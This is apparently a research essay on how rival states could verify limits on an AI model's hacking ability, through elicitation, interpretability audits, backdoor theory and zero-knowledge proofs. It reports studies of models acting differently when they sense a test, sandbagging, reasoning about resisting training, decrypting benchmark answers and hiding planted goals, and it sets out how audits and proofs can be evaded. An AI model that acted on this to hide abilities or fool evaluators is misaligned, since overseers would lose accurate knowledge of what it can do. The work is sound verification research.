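A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's conduct, readings of its internals linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

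A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These figures are tentative because they come from one task and the work took only a couple of days.

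Other results are less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The same effect may explain the Fable result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed.

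Almost all of this work concerns conduct, such as cheating or ignoring a warning, so the percentages should not be read as rates of sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). But the work does suggest that a verifier should conceal what a test is for. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to turn the problem to the tester's advantage. The tester gives the model harmless data-analysis questions, tells it that a high score will count as a sign of dangerous ability, and checks whether its score drops. A drop would show that the model will sandbag, but not what it is hiding.

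Training doesn't completely solve the problem of hidden abilities. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam, 2026) cites reports that GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.2 have reasoned about how training would change them. A model that performed well during training to avoid being changed would reveal its ability on those tasks, but might still hide its ability on others. If nobody could supply correct solutions to train on, testers would have to reward the model's own successes, and a model that always failed would give them nothing to reward.

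### What the verifier should demand

The verifier's most important demand is the right to fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. Outside evaluators often get much less. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface, with the model's reasoning visible, and relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. A verifier facing a rival needs to choose the training examples itself and include every kind of task under the ceiling, or it will miss a model like Oak. It should also start from a version without safeguards, because a refusal looks like a failure in the score. Anthropic already makes such "helpful-only" versions of its models. The prover will want the training done where nobody can copy the weights, which calls for secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs.

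The tasks should be new to the model, because a model that recognises a benchmark could fail it on purpose. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a public benchmark, and decrypted its answers, which raised its chances of success. The verifier should write its own tasks and keep those it uses to score the model separate from those it uses to train it. To protect the prover, the verifier should also publish a commitment to the tasks beforehand, so that it can't swap in easier ones after seeing a low score.

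The model also needs what a real attacker would have, such as a command line, scanning software and time to read error messages. The blue team would have learned nothing about Oak from a written quiz on network security, because Oak failed only when using tools.

Finally, the two sides should state the elicitation budget: the hours of expert work, the computing power, the number of training examples and the number of attempts at each task. The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If a model had an 8% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and attempts were independent, it would solve about 57% of the tasks within ten attempts. The real gain would be smaller, since the model can't solve some tasks however often it tries. The budget must also be large enough to finish the elicitation. The blue team had a method that would have exposed Oak, but ran out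 of hours before using it.

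## Inspect the model's internals

Retraining can bring out an ability that doesn't show in a model's answers. A verifier might hope to find the same ability without retraining, by reading the numbers the model computes as it works. For such an internal test to convince a rival, both states would have to agree in advance on which inputs to run, which numbers to record, what to calculate from them, and what result counts as a failure. The prover would commit to its weights, and the test would run only on those weights. Both sides would also need to know how often the test is wrong. They can learn this only by running it on models for which they already know the correct result, usually because someone has planted a secret in some of them.

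It takes many such models to establish a low error rate. If a test raises no false alarms on 20 honest models, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 honest models with no false alarms. The largest set of test models described below has 56, and all of them are hiding something, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

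### Probes and features

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of activations for each token, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Suppose a model had only two activations. When it honestly attempts three attack tasks, the activations are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (1, 3). When a researcher tells it to fail on purpose, they are (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3, −3 and −2 for the honest attempts and +2 for each deliberate failure. A probe that computes this difference and uses a threshold of zero therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If the model later fails a task with activations of (5, 4), the probe computes +1 and flags the failure as deliberate.

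But the probe may have picked up some other difference between the groups. If the researcher phrased every instruction to fail as a stern order, the probe might be detecting stern orders, much as double negatives set off the blue team's probes in the sandbagging contest. This risk grows with the number of activations. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 examples, some probe will almost always fit the examples perfectly, even if they were sorted into groups at random. A verifier should therefore ignore how well a probe does on the examples used to build it, and test it on other models.

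Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) points out that the model may not use it. To check, a verifier could remove the "failing on purpose" pattern from the activations during a task and see whether the model starts to succeed. The paper also reports that probes for false statements are reasonably accurate but have trouble with models trained to evade them.

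A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list everything a model represents. Models seem to store more concepts than they have activations, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In the two-number model, (1, 0) might stand for network scanning, (0, 1) for French text and (1, 1) for passwords. Activations of (2, 2) could then mean scanning and French together, or passwords alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of such directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of as few features as possible, which here would be passwords alone. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

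*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It also lists problems with the method, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training restarts from a different random seed. Because features can change with the seed, two honest inspectors with the same weights could end up with different lists of features. Rival states would therefore have to agree on one autoencoder and commit to it along with the weights. Even then, they couldn't be sure that it had a feature for the ability in question.

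### Descriptions in words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Activation Oracles*. They record the activations of the model under study as it reads a prompt, add them to the oracle's own activations at marked places in a second prompt, and ask the oracle a question. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers and tested one on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

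Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, played the same game with four oracles, which were right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful information. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came back worked much better. Accuracy rose, in one case to more than double, when the oracle scored a list of 20 possible words. An inspector that can list the abilities a model might be hiding should therefore ask which of those it is hiding, rather than what it is hiding in general.

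Natural language autoencoders depend much less on examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards a close match. The rebuilt activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

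Anthropic has used this tool to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed it by finding faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

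The descriptions can also be false. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description might name a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Training doesn't directly penalize such errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the training score is based on comparing one list of numbers with another, not on whether the description is true.

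In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later fell even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. A verifier therefore can't judge how much the descriptions reveal by how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. A short final round of training that penalized false claims made the descriptions more accurate, but longer training of this kind made them vague.

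One of these tests is particularly relevant to limits on abilities. The researchers showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. They then checked whether a description of the activations could reveal that the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Abilities are facts of this kind, because they concern what the model would do with better prompts or tools.

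### Audits of models with planted secrets

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues in March 2025, tested whether human teams could find a goal planted in a model. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit such errors and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

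This result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

Testing a single planted goal gives little basis for estimating an error rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, all from Llama 3.3 70B. There was one model for each combination of 14 planted behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten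 guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without inspecting the target's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. One internal tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, reduced success to 22.3% because the altered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

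The table shows how the five internal tools, on average, changed the agent's success rate compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing it | Examples of evasive answers | Almost none |
| Documents describing it | Evasive answers rewarded, confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
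| Conversations showing it | Evasive answers rewarded, confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit, partly because the agent ran on a small model and often missed what the tools had found. For one model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have investigated those features. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

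### Proofs that use an explanation

All these methods depend on someone's interpretation, and a prover could offer a persuasive but wrong one. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu call this "explanation theater" and worry that it would give auditors false confidence (*Interpretability as Alignment*, 2025). Compact proofs avoid this problem, but so far they have worked only for tiny models.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small models, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They wanted to prove that a model's average accuracy is at least some number *b*. The obvious way is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows so fast with the length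 of the list that it is infeasible for larger models.

The researchers then worked out how the models find the answer. A model attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the list hardly matters. A proof that uses this explanation can check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst possible order, instead of checking every list. Using more of the explanation makes the proof even shorter.

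| Proof | Approximate calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume that anything left unexplained does as much damage as possible, and these worst cases add up across the parts of the model. A bad explanation weakens the guarantee in the same way, but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A verifier could run that program on a rival's explanation without trusting the rival.

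The method could also prove an upper limit on a model's ability. It works for any score with an exact definition, so the two states could score failures. A proof that the model fails at least 80% of attack tasks would cap its success at 20%. But they would need an exact mathematical definition of the tasks, including how the target networks respond, and nobody has one. The models studied so far are also far smaller than those that matter. Even Qwen3-8B has about a million times as many weights as the models Gross and colleagues studied. Later work has extended the method to models that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have done by hand, as the main obstacle to going further. AI systems might write them instead, but that wouldn't stop the worst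 cases from adding up.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some hidden mechanisms may be beyond any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key flip the result for any input by changing that input slightly. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The paper proves two main theorems, which differ in what the inspector can see.

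If the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, the theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of cryptography. The dishonest builder adds a signature checker to the model. When part of an input is a valid signature, the checker changes the output. Nobody can produce such an input without the signing key, so the inspector can test for years and never see the model misbehave. An inspector with the weights might notice the checker but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

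If the inspector has the weights and the training data, the theorem covers much simpler models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. For networks that use cosine functions, known as Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve. For a similar network built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, it assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. In both cases the builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an inspector who checked everything else would find nothing wrong.

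The second theorem doesn't cover large language models, because training adjusts all their weights, but it does rule out any general guarantee that an inspector with the weights will find whatever is there. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a builder can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual method of training. A verifier who tried to fine-tune such a model would recover nothing, but the model's failure to learn even a trivial new task would reveal the tampering.

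Two of the same researchers later co-wrote a response to their own result, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024). It shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, as people wash germs off their hands without seeing them. The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, then has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u* and add the two results. Each round uses the program three times, so it should go wrong at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats this many times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

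The paper proves that similar methods work for models when the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, not the suspect model, so a dishonest builder can't violate them. But the task of breaking into computer networks has no known structure of this kind. The method also protects a user from the builder, whereas under the cyber-attack agreement the builder is the user, so a state could let the verifier clean a copy of its model and keep using the original with the key.

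### The rival's objections

A rival shown a clean result will probably say that the prover trained the model to pass. If the two states agreed on a probe a year ago, the prover has had a year to train against it. Google's accidental penalty made a model's written reasoning look better while its conduct got worse, and a penalty on probe readings could plausibly make activations look better in the same way. In *AuditBench*, the internal tools stopped helping when models were trained harder not to confess. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large group of researchers, calls models that learn to evade interpretability and auditing tools a grand challenge.

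The verifier can reduce this risk by having the prover commit to its weights before the verifier chooses the inputs and layers and trains its own probes. The prover will still know roughly what kind of tool to expect, but it can't train against one that doesn't exist yet. The verifier should also train its own oracle rather than accept one from the prover. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

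The rival can also object that error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Torrielli and colleagues' oracle was right 6% of the time when it read activations halfway through the layers of Qwen3.6-27B, and 41% of the time when it read them three quarters of the way through. For another model, the best place to read them was a quarter of the way through. Some of Bazzani and Mossing's tests measure whether descriptions reveal facts that the model can't report itself, such as a writer's native language. These tests don't work for more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which can report many of these facts from the text alone.

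Closely related models are less of a problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, rebuilding their activations almost as well. The verifier could therefore make its test models from several dozen copies of the prover's model. It would train some to hide an ability, leave others honest, and measure how often the internal test was right. The prover would have to allow this training, as it would for the retraining test. The results would also apply only to abilities hidden in the same way the verifier hid them.

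Another problem is that an inspector who can read activations in plain language may learn far more than whether the model can attack networks. At Anthropic, the descriptions led researchers to a flaw in the company's training data, and a rival's inspectors could learn about the prover's data the same way. Sengupta and colleagues list leaks of proprietary information among the security risks of interpretability, and mention proposals to limit what each inspector sees according to their role.

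The two states could run the test in sealed hardware that released only a pass or a fail. This would suit a probe with a fixed threshold, but an auditor has to read odd results, form guesses and follow them up, and each step reveals something about the model. An AI agent could do that work inside the sealed hardware and release only its conclusion. Both states would then have to trust the agent, and in *AuditBench* an auditing agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs, averaged across tools, on the models that were hardest to audit.

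## Prove a test result without revealing the weights

For a test with fixed questions, a state could run the test itself instead of trusting an auditing agent, and send its rival the score with a mathematical proof that the score is correct. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call this verifiable testing. The proof ties the score to a committed model, a declared set of questions and an agreed scoring method, and the rival can check it without seeing the weights.

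*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for language models. An honest prover should always be able to convince the verifier, and a dishonest one should have a negligible chance of getting a false score accepted. Checking the proof should also take much less work than running the model.

The proof covers the model's forward pass, the computation that turns a piece of text into probabilities for the next token. The forward pass mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices, with a few other functions in between.

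### Turning the model into whole numbers

Proof systems work in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime and results wrap around like the hours on a clock. If *p* is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. A model's weights are mostly fractions, so the prover multiplies each one by an agreed scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. At a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37, and −0.37 becomes −37, which wraps around to 101 − 37 = 64.

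Wrapping can let a cheater pass a check with a wrong answer. When *p* is 101, the correct product 12 × 9 = 108 wraps to 7, so a check would accept either 108 or 7. Designers can prevent this by choosing a *p* larger than any number in the model, but arithmetic with small numbers is faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about 540 million, so *Sable* has to include limits on every quantity to rule out wrapping.

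The prover then publishes a commitment to the converted weights.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Suppose that A holds a layer's input, B holds its weights, and the prover claims that their product is C. Each inner bracket is one row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]  C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier could multiply A by B itself. But it is quicker to pick a random list of numbers *r*, here (1, 2), and multiply both sides by that:

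- B*r* = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
- A(B*r*) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
- C*r* = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, C*r* would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

The check saves no work on matrices this small, but for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the full product takes about 69 billion.

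The prover must not know *r* in advance. If it did, it could claim a bottom row of (45, 49), which also gives 143 when *r* is (1, 2). But when *r* is (1, 3), the false row gives 192 and the true one 193. In a finite field, any particular false product passes the check with at most one in *p* of the possible lists *r*. Liang and colleagues use a *p* of about 2²⁵⁵, so a false product has no realistic chance of passing.

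This example shows that checking can take little computation, but it doesn't keep the weights secret, because the verifier used B, which holds them. The commitments keep the weights secret, and to use them the verifier needs a check that doesn't require all of B.

zkLLMPoT and many similar systems use a procedure called sumcheck. Take the bottom right entry of C, which is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. The line 3 + *t* passes through the two numbers from A, at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and the line 6 + 2*t* passes through the two from B. Multiplying the lines gives 18 + 12*t* + 2*t*². The prover sends this formula, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 18 and 32, add up to 50.

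The verifier then picks a random *t*, say 5, where the formula gives 128. It now only has to check whether the two lines have the values 8 and 16 there, since 8 × 16 = 128. A prover who falsely claimed a total of 51 could send 18 + 12*t* + 3*t*², which matches that total but gives 153 at *t* = 5. Two different formulas of this type can agree at no more than two values of *t*.

A claim about the output has now become one claim about the input (8) and one about the weights (16). Larger tables need more rounds, but a sum of a million products takes only about 20. The prover settles the claim about the weights by proving that the committed weights give that value, which cryptographers call opening the commitment at a point. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the two sides repeat the procedure for that layer and continue back to the first. The verifier already has the first layer's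 input, which is the test question.

### Looking up the harder functions

Some parts of a model need more than multiplication and addition. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The usual solution is a public table that lists every allowed input with its rounded output. The prover then shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

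It can do this for all the pairs at once. Suppose the table contains the values 2, 3 and 5, and the prover used 2 twice and 5 once. Then, for a random number β:

1/(β+2) + 1/(β+2) + 1/(β+5) = 2/(β+2) + 0/(β+3) + 1/(β+5)

The left side has one term for each value used, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. If the prover had slipped in a 4, the left side would contain 1/(β+4), and no set of counts on the right would match it except by luck. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can handle them.

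A table covering every exponential would be enormous, so Liang and colleagues split each exponent into digits, roughly as *e*^−3.47 can be split into *e*^−3 × *e*^−0.4 × *e*^−0.07, and use a small table for each digit. Even so, softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for their smaller models. The verifier computes the tables itself, because a prover who could choose them could change what the model does.

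### Hiding the weights

zkLLMPoT uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a row of two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, the prover publishes

*w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + *ρh*

where *g*₁, *g*₂ and *h* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and *ρ* is a fresh random number. Without *ρ*, a rival could guess a row, compute its commitment and see whether it matched. Such guesses are realistic because converted weights take few different values. With *ρ*, the published value is equally consistent with every possible row, so no amount of computing power can extract the weights from it.

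The commitment is less secure against a dishonest prover. The difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem stops the prover from opening the commitment to different weights, but a large quantum computer could solve that problem. A state with such a machine could swap its model after committing.

The rest of the proof can leak too. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learned that the line through two weights has the value 16 at *t* = 5. Enough values like this would let the verifier solve for the weights. Sable doesn't hide these values, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Liang and colleagues add random masks to the formulas and prove each opening without sending the row of numbers behind it, but they say the auditor still sees the value at the chosen point. A state planning many audits should have its own cryptographers check whether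 those values could together reveal the weights.

### Agree, commit, ask, prove

zkLLMPoT has four steps. The auditor and the trainer first agree on what to measure and which scores are acceptable, and the trainer turns the model's architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations. The trainer then commits to the weights. Only after that does the auditor choose the test material and send it over. Finally, the trainer runs the model and returns the score with a proof, and the auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

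The order matters because a trainer who saw the questions first could prepare a model for them. A company advertising its model would train it to do well on those questions, while a state under the cyber-attack agreement would train it to fail them. Once the trainer has committed, it can pass off a false score only by defeating the cryptography, and Liang and colleagues put the chance of that at about 1 in 2¹²⁷. Agreeing on the measure first also protects the prover, since a hostile auditor can't lower the score ceiling after seeing the result.

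The standard measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means that the typical probability it gave to each correct token rose from about 27% to about 37%. Their system could easily detect a difference of this size.

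To apply this to attack ability, the auditor could send written solutions to attack tasks and ask for proof that the model assigns them low probability. This would be rather weak evidence that the model can't carry out the attacks, because it may assign low probability to one expert's solution and still break into the network another way.

The auditor could also misuse the measure to learn about the training data. Liang and colleagues suggest using the loss on a single text to check whether a model has memorised it, because an unusually low loss is evidence that the text was in the training data. A rival could submit a document it suspected the other side of stealing, or one from a possible source of the training data. The two states could prevent this by allowing only averages over many texts, or by having the prover show that the score is below the ceiling without revealing it.

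*zkLLMPoT* also guarantees secrecy only against an auditor who follows the procedure while trying to learn secrets, and rival states can't safely assume that of each other. A standard technique can compute the random challenges from a hash of the earlier messages so that the auditor doesn't choose them, though the auditor would still choose the questions.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor and inputs of 512 tokens. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but a trainer does this only once per model.

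Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing the main operations separately, on artificial numbers in tables of the right size, and adding up the results. For some operations they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. They did not time a complete proof for a real model, which would probably take longer because the totals cover only the main operations.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

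Proofs for language models have improved quickly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed bundling proofs of many individual answers into a certificate for a benchmark score, so that a company could keep its weights private. Tools at the time included ZKML, which converts models written in a common programming framework into equations for a general-purpose proof system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach is convenient but tends to be slower than a system built for one type of model.

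zkLLM, also from 2024, was designed for language models and handled up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a later measurement on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, in which proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4. The following year, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a faster method for the much smaller GPT-2, which needs about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, converted DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, into an integer version by splitting its matrices into small pieces, proving each piece and merging the proofs.

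In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

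| System | Model | Proving time | Designed to hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
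| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

The times come from different hardware and different checks. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof checks a single output token by default, the one the model rates most likely after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply.

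According to Anthropic, FlashProve also has better protection against quantum computers because it relies on hash functions rather than discrete logarithms. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports this and a limit of 1,024 tokens per request.

A rival would need to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and wrote one of their two verifiers in it. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. An error in the verifier could make it accept a false score, and an error in the prover's software could leak weights. Since the code is public, each state could inspect it or write its own version of the part it depends on.

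Other methods take much less computation, but they are less suitable for rivals. The paper that measured zkLLM proposes that the prover commit to all the model's activations, then reveal the activations along one random path through the network and the weights that connect them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds. However, every proof reveals some of the weights, and Allen and colleagues explain that the method protects mainly against a provider who runs a different model. Security against a prover who invents the activations is still an open problem.

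### A prover that wants to fail

Most of these systems are meant to catch a company that advertises an expensive model and serves a cheaper one. A state under the cyber-attack agreement would have the opposite motive, because it would want its committed model to fail the test. It could cheat by exploiting some details that matter little to a paying customer.

A prover could exploit randomness to make a model look less capable than it is. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The prover could rerun each task until the model fails, then submit that genuine failure. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number the client supplies and including them in the proof. FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

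A prover could also cut its model's answers short. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept a shortened reply as valid, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped when its rules required. A customer would notice half an answer and complain, but an inspector might record it as a failed attack.

The conversion to whole numbers is another weak point, because the proof covers the converted copy, not the model the state normally runs. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token matched the original model's choice at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Such differences don't necessarily change test scores much. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But nobody has measured the effect on long attack tasks, where one different token can change everything that follows. A dishonest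 prover could also look for a way of rounding that damages attack ability more than other skills.

The two states could agree on a conversion program and require each side to prove that it used that program. A simpler rule would allow each state to run only the converted version of its model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, but running the converted model without proofs takes far less time.

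*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system that avoids conversion. It records what the ordinary model computes and then proves randomly chosen parts of the record, allowing for small rounding errors. At the default settings, its guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the output tokens break the rules. This may be enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model. But a state could make an attack fail by changing a single command, and Song says the system doesn't guard against small changes to the output.

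### From a quiz to an attack

FlashProve could already prove the result of a simple test with a reasonable amount of computing. One graphics processor would need roughly an hour for 400 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each, with single-letter answers. But as with Oak, a written quiz would reveal little about whether a model can attack networks.

A serious test gives the model a target network, software tools and plenty of time. Suppose each of the 400 tasks takes 200,000 tokens, or 80 million in total. At FlashProve's speed, one processor would take about eight days to produce the proofs. The real figure might be ten times higher, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the text's length. In Sable, these comparisons already account for about half the work at 16,384 tokens. A state could still afford a hundred processors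 for a day or so. The greater obstacle is that nobody has shown a system that can produce proofs for texts this long.

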